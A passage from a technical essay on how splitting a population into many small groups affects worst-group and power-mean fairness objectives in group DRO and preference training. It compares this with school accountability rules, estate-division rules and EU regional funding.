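k(1−p)(2−p)σ² / (2·n_A·u_A²).

With fifty fragments, the added priority is 0.12% at p = −1 and 2.2% at p = −9. This raises A's share of the weight from 50% to about 50.03% and 50.5%, respectively, which is negligible for most purposes.

This is the earlier approximation for fragments that really differ, with the variance of the chance error in place of the variance of the true averages, so both kinds of variation increase A's weight in the same way. The errors affect the formula's result only through their variance, whatever their distribution. Chesher and Schluter (2002), in *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error*, found that this is also true of the approximate effect of measurement error on many standard indices of inequality and poverty.

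The approximation is good when (1−p) times the standard error, divided by u_A, is well below 1. At p = −9, this ratio is 0.2 with fifty fragments and 0.63 with five hundred. In the latter case, the formula gives an increase of 22%, compared with 26% from a more exact calculation. The ratio reaches 1 at about p = −49 for fifty fragments and p = −15 for five hundred. For more negative p, the formula is unreliable and the few lowest scores start to dominate, much as they do under maximin.

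It also fails when measured welfare can come close to zero, because the raw weight then has no upper limit. This is not a concern in the example, where a fragment of 100 people averaging 5 is fifty standard errors above zero, but it could be for a group whose true average is 0.2. In the 2021 paper on welfare axioms, Cousins shows that no fixed sample size is enough to estimate a weighted geometric mean of welfare to a given accuracy in every case. Power means of losses don't have this problem, and estimating one is essentially no harder than estimating each group's average loss.

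A constituency's total weight can also stay stable while the weight within it shifts considerably. At p = −9, the lowest of fifty clones typically scores about 4.78 and gets 1.6 times its proper weight, while the highest scores about 5.22 and gets 0.64 times. A's total weight rises by only 2%, so an auditor who checks only the total would miss that members of the highest-scoring clone have lost about a third of their priority by chance.

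### Counting fades and chance grows as p falls

We can compare the two effects by calculating how far an unsplit A's average would have to fall to get the same weight as the fifty clones. The counting effect is equivalent to a fall of u_A·(1 − k^(−1/(1−p))), from the previous section. The effect of chance error under a finite exponent is equivalent to a fall of approximately k(2−p)σ²/(2·n_A·u_A).

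| Exponent p | Counting, with equal weights | Chance error, with population weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 points | 0.002 points |
| −1 | 4.29 points | 0.003 points |
| −9 | 1.62 points | 0.011 points |
| exact maximin | 0 | 0.22 points |

Lowering the exponent to stop constituencies from gaining priority by being counted as more groups therefore makes the objective more sensitive to chance error. Population weights work better against that gain, but they do little to reduce the sensitivity to chance error.

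The trade-off is clearer with the smoothed maximum, where k clones under equal weights count like one group with ln(k)/β of extra loss. If their errors e are normal with variance s², the average of exp(β·e) is exp(β²s²/2), which adds another βs²/2. With fifty clones, counting adds 3.9 points at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 10, while chance error adds 0.005 and 0.05. The effect of chance error eventually stops growing in proportion to β and levels off near 0.22 as the smoothed maximum approaches the true one.

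### Guarantees when the errors aren't normal

*Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) gives bounds that don't depend on the shape of the error distribution. Although each group's sample average is unbiased, in general no unbiased estimate exists for the aggregate, because the aggregate is not a linear function of the averages. The solution is to put an interval around each group's average, then compute the aggregate once from the lower ends and once from the upper ends. If two groups' welfare estimates are 4 ± 1 and 9 ± 8, the lower ends are 3 and 1 and the upper ends are 5 and 17, so the minimum lies between 1 and 5. The second group looks much better off, but it sets the lower end of the range because its estimate is so imprecise.

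For power means of losses with an exponent of 1 or more, which include the largest group loss, Cousins also bounds the average error. With g groups and m people sampled from each, the estimate is on average at least as high as the truth, and exceeds it by at most

r·ln(e·g)/(3m) + √(2v·ln(e·g)/m).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, r is the range of possible losses and, for the largest loss, v is the largest variance in any group. For A's fifty fragments, with scores between 0 and 10, the bound is 0.48, about twice the 0.22 from the normal calculation, because it must hold for every distribution with that range and variance, including very skewed ones. If m is n_A/k, the bound's main term also grows roughly as √(k · ln k).

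Cousins worries that a model can look fair in training but serve minority groups badly afterwards, because these groups often supply little data and the model can fit the quirks of their samples. Cousins recommends adding a margin for error to each group's estimated loss, then choosing the model that does best on those pessimistic figures. This is sensible if the small groups are real minorities that researchers have neglected, but it increases the reward for splitting if they are clones. A margin of two standard errors lowers the estimated welfare of each of A's fifty fragments by another 0.20, but lowers B's by only 0.03. B's true average would then have to be about 0.39 below A's, instead of 0.22, for B to have an even chance of coming last.

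Splitting a group can also direct more data collection to it. Cousins estimates how much one more observation from a group would tighten the bound on the aggregate. This gain is proportional to the group's weight times its margin of error, divided by the number of people already sampled from it, with a further factor that favours groups with high losses. Under population weights, the gain from one more person in a clone is therefore √k times the gain from one more person in an unsplit A, or about seven times for fifty clones. A survey that samples wherever the gain is largest will at first spend its budget on A. This reduces the chance error, but the survey samples B's members less only because of how the designer listed the groups.

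### School awards in California

Around 2000, a California school award program came close to a natural experiment on how noisy subgroups affect a worst-group rule. The state paid awards to schools whose test scores had improved by a target amount over the previous year. The target had to be met by the whole school and by every "numerically significant" group within it, which could be a racial or ethnic group or the socioeconomically disadvantaged students. A group counted if it had more than 30 students and made up at least 15% of the school, or if it had more than 100 students.

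This works like maximin with a pass mark. The school wins only if its lowest group result, measured as improvement minus target, is at least zero. One very successful group cannot make up for another that misses by a point. Under a maximin objective, a group with a low score gets help, whereas in California the school lost its award. The error that would favour a finely divided constituency therefore worked against schools with many groups.

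Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems*, compared elementary schools by size and by number of significant groups. These are the results for the smallest fifth of schools:

| Significant groups | Schools | Average improvement in points | Share winning an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 33.4 | 82% |
| 2 | 343 | 45.6 | 73% |
| 3 | 349 | 42.2 | 59% |
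| 4 or more | 51 | 36.0 | 47% |

Schools with four or more groups improved slightly more than schools with one, but won much less often. Schools with two groups improved by twelve points more than schools with one and still won less often. The last row has only 51 schools, so the 47% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is small compared with the 35-point gap.

Kane and Staiger compare the rule to making a school flip a coin once for each group and giving it an award only if every flip comes up heads. With fair coins, a school with one group would win half the time and a school with four would win one time in sixteen. Actual success rates were much higher than half. In schools with white, African American and Latino groups, those groups met their targets 83%, 87% and 90% of the time, respectively. If their results were independent, all three would meet their targets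 in 65% of these schools. The actual figure was 69%, so the groups' results were close to separate coin flips.

Independent results don't prove that chance is responsible, since a school might really improve its teaching for one group and neglect another. But two other findings point towards chance. Kane and Staiger had estimated that between 50% and 80% of the variation in annual changes in test scores comes from sampling or one-off events and doesn't persist. The disadvantage of having more groups was also smaller where the groups were larger. In the largest fifth of schools, 88% of those with one group won, compared with 69% of those with four or more. There is no obvious reason for a pure counting effect to shrink as schools get bigger. The remaining 19-point gap could be noise or real differences between groups.

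The rule hurt the students it was supposed to help, because African American and Latino students were more likely to attend schools with several groups. Kane and Staiger estimate that the rule lowered the chance of attending an award-winning school by about 5 percentage points for African American students and 2.5 for Latino students. At roughly $124 per student, their schools together lost over $6 million a year.

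A rule like this could still be worth having if it made schools pay more attention to minority students. Kane and Staiger tested this by comparing schools where a minority made up just under 15% of students with schools where it made up just over 15% and so usually counted separately. African American and Latino students' scores did not jump at the threshold. The comparison is imperfect, because schools near the threshold might prepare to cross it in a later year, which would make the two sets of schools behave alike.

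## Following the effect through group DRO and preference training

The calculations so far assume that each group is measured once and that the objective turns the scores into priorities. Training repeats this thousands of times, on scores that change as the model learns, and practical methods often add a correction for small groups. These details can change the effect of splitting a group. Exact maximin is unaffected by clones, for example, but the standard group DRO algorithm becomes nearly unaffected only after a long run.

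### The group DRO algorithm

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to one. In its usual batch form, each step goes as follows:

1. Measure the average loss of each group among the examples in the current batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to one again.
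4. Adjust the model to reduce the losses, scaling each group's contribution by its weight.

At each step, an older algorithm put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Their method changes the group weights gradually, and they proved that if you average the models produced during training, the averaged model's worst-group loss approaches the lowest possible value. The proof requires convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks don't have, so it doesn't cover the method's main use.

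### The head start from equal weights

The weights usually start out equal. With A in fifty fragments and B whole, A therefore begins with 50/51 of the total, or 98%. If the fragments are clones with the same loss L_A, then after T updates A's combined weight relative to B's is

k · exp(η · Σ (L_A − L_B)),

where the sum runs over the updates. B catches up only when its accumulated excess loss reaches ln(k)/η. With fifty clones and η = 0.01, the step size that Alloula and colleagues used, that total is 391. B's loss would have to stay 0.1 above A's for about 3,900 updates.

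If the losses stay constant, these are the weights of the smoothed maximum with β equal to η times the number of updates. Training therefore starts at β = 0, the plain average with equal weights, where a group gains most from being cloned. It approaches exact maximin only after many updates.

Many runs stop long before that. In one set of experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained their image models for one pass through the data in batches of 128, which gives 38 updates for the bird photographs and about 1,270 for the celebrity photographs. At η = 0.01, B's average loss would have to exceed A's by about 10 to overcome the head start that fifty clones give A within 38 updates, and by 0.31 to overcome it within 1,270.

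Equal weights can also lower worst-group accuracy when no group has been split. Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often while training a model to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Accuracy in the worst of the six groups was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO. They suspect that equal sampling overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others.

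### Noise that averages out and noise that doesn't

The losses in step 2 are very noisy for small groups. Each of A's fifty fragments has 1% of the data, so a batch of 128 contains 1.3 of its members on average, compared with 64 members of B. About 28% of batches contain none of a given fragment's members, and in many others the fragment's average loss comes from one person.

A small step size makes this noise fairly harmless, because the errors differ from batch to batch and largely cancel. After 3,900 updates at η = 0.01, batch noise will typically have changed a fragment's weight by less than a factor of two. The older algorithm lacked this protection. If it had picked the worst group from the losses in a single batch, it would almost never have picked B, because some fragment represented by only one or two people would nearly always have looked worse by chance.

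The error from having only 100 people in a fragment doesn't cancel out, because every pass through the data repeats it. The lowest-scoring of fifty clones is usually about 0.22 too low. If the losses stayed fixed, 3,900 updates would multiply its weight by e^(0.01 × 3,900 × 0.22), or more than 5,000, relative to a clone whose score was accurate. In practice, the losses change as the model responds to the extra weight. The model can learn something that helps everyone in A, or it can fit the quirks of those 100 people, which helps nobody outside the sample.

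### The adjustment for group size

Sagawa and colleagues also add a term to each group's training loss:

adjusted loss = L_g + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the designer tunes. They had noticed that models overfit small groups more than large ones. In one of their bird models, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. The extra term makes training work harder on groups whose test results are likely to disappoint, and its 1/√n_g form comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting.

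The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on the birds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on the celebrity photographs. Average accuracy on the birds fell by about three points. The best value of C for the birds was 2. At C = 4 the adjustment overcompensated, and small groups did better while large ones did worse.

Splitting A into k equal fragments multiplies its adjustment by √k. This advantage doesn't wear off as the head start does, because the term is added at every update and stays the same size however long training lasts. If training can trade A's loss against B's, it settles where the adjusted losses are equal, which leaves B's actual loss higher by C(√k − 1)/√n_A. For the example, with n_A = 5,000, B's excess loss is:

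| Fragments of A | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.51 |

Chance differences between the clones come on top of this.

The reason for the adjustment doesn't apply to clones. How badly a model overfits a group depends on how much relevant data it has learned from. For a clone, that data includes all 5,000 people in A, because the other fragments follow the same patterns, but the formula counts only the 100 people in the clone. Group size alone can't distinguish a clone from a real minority with its own patterns. The model may have only 100 relevant examples for such a minority, and then the larger adjustment is appropriate.

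*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) keeps the adjustment but lets each example belong to several groups with different probabilities. A group's size is the sum of its members' probabilities. This is useful for a photograph whose background shows both land and water, but it also allows a group to be split without putting its members into separate subgroups. Suppose a classifier that can't distinguish between A's members gives each of them a 2% chance of belonging to each of fifty groups. All fifty have exactly A's average loss, with no sampling noise between them, but each has a nominal size of 100 and an adjustment seven times A's.

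### When the model fits every training group

Large neural networks can often classify nearly every training example correctly, including those in the smallest group. All the training losses are then close to zero, so multiplying the group weights by exp(η · loss) barely changes them, and there is little error left to correct. When Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training settings, group DRO reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group on all three data sets. On the celebrity photographs, its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with standard training.

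Group DRO worked much better when a strong penalty on large model parameters or early stopping kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose to 86.7% with the penalty and 88.3% with early stopping. Standard training with the same restrictions scored only 37.8% and 25.0%, respectively, so group DRO and the restrictions were both necessary.

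But someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty, the stopping time and C. Sagawa and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training. Choosing this way takes the minimum over groups again, with fewer examples in each group. For the bird images, they built a validation set with better-balanced backgrounds than the training data. They warn that tuning on a skewed set would probably be harder and noisier.

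Suppose the validation set contains 1,000 people from each constituency, and the model's true accuracy is 90% for everyone. Each of A's fifty fragments then has twenty people, and under the binomial distribution the lowest measured accuracy among them averages about 73%. B's measured accuracy is usually within a point of 90%. A setting that lowered B's true accuracy to 80% would usually not change the worst-group score, so the designer could adopt it without noticing the drop. The designer would also tend to keep whichever setting happened to suit the few people in A's lowest fragments. Both problems can occur even if group DRO weighted every fragment correctly during training.

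### More groups need more data

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, study how many examples group DRO needs when the losses are convex. With m groups, their methods need a number of examples proportional to m · ln(m)/ε² to get within ε of the best worst-group loss. No method can guarantee this with many fewer, because the known lower limit is proportional to m/ε². Going from two groups to 51 raises that limit about 25-fold. The limit allows for groups that all differ, so cloned groups could in principle need far fewer examples, but only if the algorithm exploited their similarity.

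On a fixed data set, splitting the population into more groups increases computing time. The algorithm in Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, has a guaranteed running time proportional to m · √(n̄ · ln m)/ε, where m is the number of groups and n̄ is the average number of examples per group. If the total number of examples is fixed, n̄ shrinks as m grows, and the guaranteed time rises as √(m · ln m). Going from two groups to 51 multiplies it by about twelve. These are worst-case guarantees, and real runs may slow down much less.

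Zhang and colleagues also worry that a single outlying group can dominate the maximum, so they propose minimizing the average loss of several of the worst groups instead. This reduces the influence of outliers but brings back the counting effect that exact maximin avoids. If the average covers the ten worst of 51 groups, all ten can be clones of A.

### Experiments with finer groups

The main evidence that splitting does little harm comes from Alloula and colleagues. They trained 306 models on four data sets (handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments), repeating each combination of method and grouping with three random seeds. Randomly halving every group had no significant effect on overall performance, and the accuracy of the worse-off subgroup barely changed. It went from 77.9% to 77.8% when the groups were combinations of the misleading attribute and the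 label, and from 69.9% to 70.0% with less useful groups.

Their explanation concerns which mixtures of examples a method can create by reweighting the groups. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how close reweighting could bring the biased training data to the balanced test data. Halving the groups left the smallest achievable divergence at 0.113, as one would expect of clones. Two random halves contain nearly the same mixture, so shifting weight between them changes almost nothing.

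When Alloula and colleagues divided the training data into four groups at random, performance was generally worse than with standard training. The smallest achievable distance was 0.527, the same as with no reweighting, so reweighting these groups could not help. Alloula and colleagues think the methods are somewhat inferior to standard training when there is no useful grouping. Chance differences between the groups could add to the harm under group DRO, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because accuracy in the worse-off subgroup was 69.3% with random groups and 70.5% with standard training, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds.

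These results are reassuring about modest splits of reasonably large groups, but they are much weaker evidence about splits into hundreds of tiny ones. The rarest combinations of attribute and label each made up 6.25% of the data, so after halving they still had up to about 100 examples in the X-ray data and nearly 1,900 in the digits. A two-way split also creates very little chance error. On average, the lower of two random halves looks worse than it is by 0.8 times the unsplit group's standard error, compared with 16 times for the lowest of fifty fragments and 68 times for the lowest of five hundred. Alloula and colleagues used the size adjustment with C = 1, and halving a group multiplies that adjustment by only 1.4, compared with 22 for a five-hundred-way split. An effect too small to see in these experiments could therefore be large with many more groups.

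In a supplementary experiment on the same celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues used 64 groups instead of four. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes with no particular connection to the problem, such as glasses and smiling. The original smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 training examples, so dividing it among the 32 combinations of the five attributes left an average of 43 in each. With the 64 groups, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, far better than the 37.8% from standard training but almost eight points below the 86.7% it achieved with the original groups.

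Sagawa and colleagues fairly present this as a sign that group DRO tolerates an inexact list of groups. The result is hard to interpret as a test of splitting, because lipstick is an imperfect substitute for gender, and that mismatch could account for much of the loss. They also divided every original group by the same attributes, so the result doesn't show what happens to a group left whole while another splits.

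### Penalties for uncertainty in preference learning

Small samples cause another problem in preference training. A reward model trained on a few comparisons will overrate some answers by chance, and further training pushes the language model towards those answers. One remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value it gets from any reward model that fits the data reasonably well.

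Mukherjee and colleagues find that when each group has its own reward model, the range of plausible models has a width of order 1/√n_g. Splitting A into fifty fragments makes the range about seven times as wide for each fragment, which lowers the fragment's pessimistic score even when its estimate is exactly right. The size adjustment in group DRO follows the same pattern, but its justification is different.

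*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* applies pessimism to several parties at once, giving each the same weight in the objective and taking the list of parties as given. It assumes that the parties' reward models share some structure, and its bound on the estimation error is proportional to

√[(r² + d·r²·ln(d)/M + ln(M/δ)) / n].

Here M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from each, d is the number of features of an answer, r is the much smaller number of shared dimensions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If every party splits into k, M rises by a factor of k and n falls by the same factor. After division by n, the middle term doesn't change, because it comes from learning the shared structure from everybody's data together, while the other two terms grow at least k-fold. Sharing therefore removes only part of the penalty on fragments.

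An example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* shows how the penalty changes the outcome. Half the population values three answers at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Maximin picks the compromise, which gives both halves ½. Suppose the first half then splits into fifty fragments and the system can randomize between answers. If a group the size of one half has 0.02 subtracted from its score for uncertainty, each fragment has about 0.14 subtracted. To make the penalized scores equal, the system has to give the first half an average of 0.56 and the second half 0.44, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the estimates contain no error.

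In real systems the penalty also depends on the policy, since some answers resemble the training comparisons more closely than others. A fragment's pessimistic score can therefore rise because the policy produces more answers like those in the comparisons, even if the fragment's members like these answers no better. Some of the priority that the fragment receives then reduces uncertainty about its members' welfare rather than improving their welfare.

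All these guarantees assume that people answer honestly. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that people may be able to gain by misreporting under such rules, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this problem by taking the median of the labelers' pessimistic estimates.

### MaxMin-RLHF with small minorities

MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect a minority that a pooled reward model neglects. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether it still works when the minority is small. They first repeated an experiment from the original MaxMin-RLHF paper, in which the majority wants positive film reviews and the minority wants concise ones. The minority's results nearly matched the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

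They then simulated new groups on two tasks. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted texts that were mainly positive but also short. For school mathematics, everyone wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred detailed reasoning. The table gives average scores under MaxMin-RLHF. The last row gives the scores when the same objective was trained on the true rewards instead of estimates.

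| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, minority | Reviews, majority | Mathematics, minority | Mathematics, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.445 | 0.239 | 0.405 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.567 | 0.137 | 0.687 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.592 | 0.194 | 0.574 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.538 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.296 | 0.522 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.415 | 0.784 |

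On the film reviews, the minority's score falls steadily as its share of the data shrinks. The majority's score is also lowest when the minority is smallest, and far below what was possible. Training on a badly estimated reward seems to have produced a model that suited neither group.

The mathematics results are less orderly. The minority did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%, and better with 15% than with 20%. The reported margins of error are no more than 0.004, so noise in the scoring can't explain this. Training the same system twice may give quite different results. The 20% threshold comes from one simulated task and a small language model, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rule. In theory, the accuracy of a group's reward model depends on how many comparisons the group supplies, so 1% of a very large data set could be enough.

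Each of the fifty fragments in our example also has 1% of the data. If the designer fits a separate reward model to each, every fragment is in the position of the smallest minority in the table, even though A as a whole supplies half the data. (Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning shared traits from everybody's comparisons, which would help here.)

### The cost of finding the worst-off group

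A maximin method must identify the worst-off group before it can help that group. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how much data is enough. For a fixed number of possible answers, their bound includes a term that grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the closest other group. Halving the gap therefore multiplies this term by sixteen. Ordinary preference training with one reward model doesn't need this extra data.

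The gap is measured through entropy, which is how widely each group's ideal policy spreads its probability over possible answers, because under the paper's assumptions the worst-off group has the highest entropy. The fourth power comes from two steps in the proof. The estimated policy's divergence from the true one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, and the error in the entropy is bounded by roughly the square root of that divergence. The entropy error is therefore of order N^(−1/4), so getting it below Δ takes about 1/Δ⁴ comparisons.

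The bound shows that this much data is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Telling two ordinary averages apart takes a number of observations proportional to 1/Δ², so a tighter proof might reduce the requirement considerably. Splitting would still make small gaps more common. If A's worst-off fragment is barely worse off than the next one, Δ is tiny and the bound requires an enormous amount of data, even though confusing those two fragments would do little harm. Choosing one of A's fragments when B is worse off would be a more serious mistake, but avoiding it depends on the gap between B and A's fragments, which splitting A into clones doesn't change.

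### Priority without benefit

Even when a fragment gets priority, its members gain only if its reward model is accurate enough to optimize. Suppose a system picks the answer with the highest estimated reward for a fragment from 100 candidates. The answers' true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. The winning answer's estimated value averages 2.51 · √(1 + s²), but its true value averages only 2.51/√(1 + s²).

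If s is 0.3 for A as a whole, the chosen answer has an average true value of 2.40. Splitting A into fifty fragments multiplies s by √50, to 2.12. An answer chosen for one fragment then has a true value of only 1.07 but an estimated value of 5.9. A's members lose more than half the benefit they would have had from one pooled reward model. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the inflated estimate also makes the fragment look well served, so priority may pass to another group before the fragment's members have gained much.

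This calculation exaggerates the loss if different clones come last at different points in training. The language model then learns from many reward models, whose errors partly cancel, leaving something closer to what A's members have in common. But if the same clone stays last, most of A's extra priority goes into satisfying a poor estimate of what 100 people want. A can then take priority away from B and still get worse answers than it would have as a single group.

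## Judging when deliberate splitting pays, and who may form a group

Extra priority is worth having only if a constituency's members benefit from what it brings. Anyone in A who proposes a split, and any auditor who suspects one, needs to know when members benefit.

### What a constituency needs in order to gain

A can gain from splitting if it can influence the group boundaries, each fragment has separate standing (its own score or weight enters the objective), and the fragments want the same change. The first two conditions are more obvious than the third, since any gain depends on luck if A can't influence the list of groups, and new names change nothing if the fragments lack separate standing.

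Suppose maximin gives one improvement to whichever group scores lowest, and the improvement is worth one point to each person who wants it. B's improvement does nothing for A. If A doesn't split, it scores lowest half the time, so its members expect half a point each. If A splits into fifty clones that all want the same improvement, one of them nearly always scores lowest, so everyone in A expects almost a full point. Each member of B then expects almost nothing, down from half a point.

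If each of the fifty fragments wants something different, the improvement helps only the fragment that happened to score lowest, so 100 people gain a point and 4,900 gain nothing. Before the scores are known, each member of A has a one in fifty chance of being in that fragment and so expects to gain 0.02 points. Without the split, the designer would have looked for whatever raised A's average most. If some compromise was worth 0.6 points to everyone in A, each member would have expected to gain 0.3 points, fifteen times as much.

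Most real cases lie between these two. If an improvement chosen for one fragment is worth s points to people in the other forty-nine, A's members expect (1 + 49s)/50 points each after the split. With the same compromise available, splitting is better for them once s exceeds about 0.29. If people in different fragments want opposite things, s is negative and the split can leave A worse off than if B had won.

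People can pool money, but not a chatbot's style of answering. If the prize is a grant, A's fragments can agree beforehand to share it, so it doesn't matter which of them comes last.

More fragments aren't always better, even when they agree completely. In the earlier example, a system uses a group's reward model to pick the best of 100 answers. Suppose that A's members gain nothing when B has priority. Smaller fragments make it more likely that A gets priority, but they also make the reward models worse.

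| Fragments of A | Chance that A gets priority | True value of the chosen answer | Expected benefit to A's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 70% | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 93% | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Five fragments do best here, and fifty do worse than no split at all. (As before, large splits look better if different clones take turns at having priority.)

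B can also respond by splitting. If both constituencies split into five groups, each gets priority half the time with a worse reward model than before, and the expected benefit is 1.04 instead of 1.20. If both split into fifty, it is 0.54. Each side has a reason to split if the other doesn't, even though both are worse off when both split.

### Splitting a claim on an estate

Economists have exact results on splitting for a simpler problem, in which several people claim more in total than an estate contains. Three common rules divide the estate as follows:

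- Proportional division pays everyone the same fraction of their claim.
- Constrained equal awards pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claimed.
- Constrained equal losses makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody's award falls below zero.

Suppose A and B each claim 2 from an estate of 2. Every rule gives each of them 1. A then transfers half its claim to a friend or an invented person, so the claims become 1, 1 and 2.

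| Rule | A's total, one claim of 2 | A's total, two claims of 1 | A's total, fifty claims of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 1 | 4/3 | 1.96 |
| Proportional | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained equal losses | 1 | 2/3 | 0.04 |

Under equal awards, each of the three claimants gets 2/3, and A collects two of these payments. Under equal losses, the shortfall of 2 is divided equally, so each claimant loses 2/3 and A bears two of these losses. If A files fifty claims, A gets 50/51 of the estate under equal awards, the same as the share of the weight that fifty clones get under equal group weights.

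Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, trace the theory to O'Neill, who introduced the formal model in 1982. O'Neill required that neither splitting a claim nor merging several should change the total award. Only proportional division satisfies this requirement along with symmetry, continuity, paying out the whole estate and ignoring claimants who claim nothing. In 1999 de Frutos separated the splitting and merging conditions, since a rule can resist splitting while rewarding merging, or the reverse.

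Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, shows how the two are related across the family of all rules that meet four conditions. Equal claims must get equal awards. Any two claimants who re-divide their combined award by the same rule must get the same awards as before. The last two conditions require that, if the estate turns out smaller or larger than announced, adjusting the first division gives the same result as starting again. Schlegel found that the three rules in the table belong to a continuous range of rules that meet all four conditions, with a single parameter θ. Equal awards is the limit as θ falls without bound, proportional division is θ = 0, and equal losses is the limit as θ rises. Economists had known of only these three, and one had conjectured that there were no others.

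A claimant can gain by splitting at every θ below zero and by merging at every θ above it. Only proportional division (θ = 0) prevents both gains. The gain grows gradually as θ moves away from zero. In the example, splitting A's claim in two raises its total from 1 to 1.12 at θ = −1 and lowers it to 0.88 at θ = 1. Lower values of θ also distribute the awards more equally, so within this family any move from proportional division towards equality gives claimants a reason to split.

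Outside the family, whether splitting pays can depend on how scarce the money is. Moreno-Ternero showed in 2007 that under the Talmud's rule for estates, claimants can't gain by splitting their claims when the estate exceeds half of the total claims. When it is less than half, they can't gain by merging their claims, and the rule therefore rewards splitting them.

### How far the estate results apply to training

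Equal awards resembles maximin because it raises the lowest award as far as the claims allow. But it rewards clones heavily, while clones don't affect exact maximin over group averages. They differ because an award is a total. When a claimant holding 1 splits in two, each half holds only ½, so the rule raises both awards. Splitting a group in half, by contrast, doesn't lower its average welfare.

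The estate results therefore apply most directly where a developer allocates totals by group, such as an equal number of examples in each training batch, an equal annotation budget or an equal number of seats on a panel. Splitting is then worthwhile for the same reason as under equal awards.

Weighting groups by population is the counterpart of dividing an estate proportionally. But the designer of a training objective has more freedom than someone dividing an estate, because population weights cancel the effect of splitting a group into identical copies, no matter how much priority the objective gives the worst-off.

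The theory also assumes that the claims are known and that splitting one reveals nothing new. It therefore doesn't cover cases where the fragments really differ, and the best-documented case of deliberate splitting relied on such differences.

### Hungary, Poland and Lithuania redraw their regions

The European Union gives money to poorer regions through its Cohesion Policy. A region counts as less developed if its GDP per person, adjusted for prices, is below 75% of the EU average. For 2021–2027, the EU pays up to 85% of project costs in such regions, compared with 40% in regions above the average. Grant amounts differ even more. According to *Territorial revisions to increase cohesion policy funding from the EU* (Zdražil and Kraftová, 2023), a region in one of the poorer member states brings in about €15 per person per year if its GDP per person is above the EU average, €121 if it is at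 75% of the average, and €210 if it is at 74%. Each percentage point below 74% adds about €8.

On 1 January 2018, Hungary, Poland and Lithuania separated their capitals from the surrounding regions. The table gives 2016 GDP per person as a percentage of the EU average, and allocations from the two funds that depend on these regions.

| Country | Old region | Capital | Remainder | Estimate for old borders | Actual allocation | Difference |
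|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 104 | 138 | 56 | €16.4 billion | €18.9 billion | +14.8% |
| Poland | 110 | 150 | 59 | €59.6 billion | €61.7 billion | +3.6% |
| Lithuania | 76 | 110 | 63 | €4.2 billion | €4.6 billion | +10.7% |

Central Hungary, with about 3 million people, had been too rich for the higher rate. Once Hungary separated Budapest, the 1.3 million people in the surrounding region of Pest qualified. Budapest lost nothing because it was already in the richest category and stayed there. Lithuania gave something up because its capital moved into the richest category, but about 70% of its people lived in the part that now qualified for the most generous treatment.

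The gain came from a real difference in GDP per person between Budapest and Pest, combined with a formula that pays a great deal for a shortfall and takes almost nothing back for a surplus. Weighting by population does not prevent such a gain. Sampling error played no part. Neither did the number of regions, because the formula multiplies an amount per person by the population, so two regions with the same GDP per person would have received the same total as one combined region.

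All three conditions for a profitable split held. Member states propose the boundaries, the EU classifies each region separately, and the money goes to the national government, which can pool it instead of spending it in the region that earned it.

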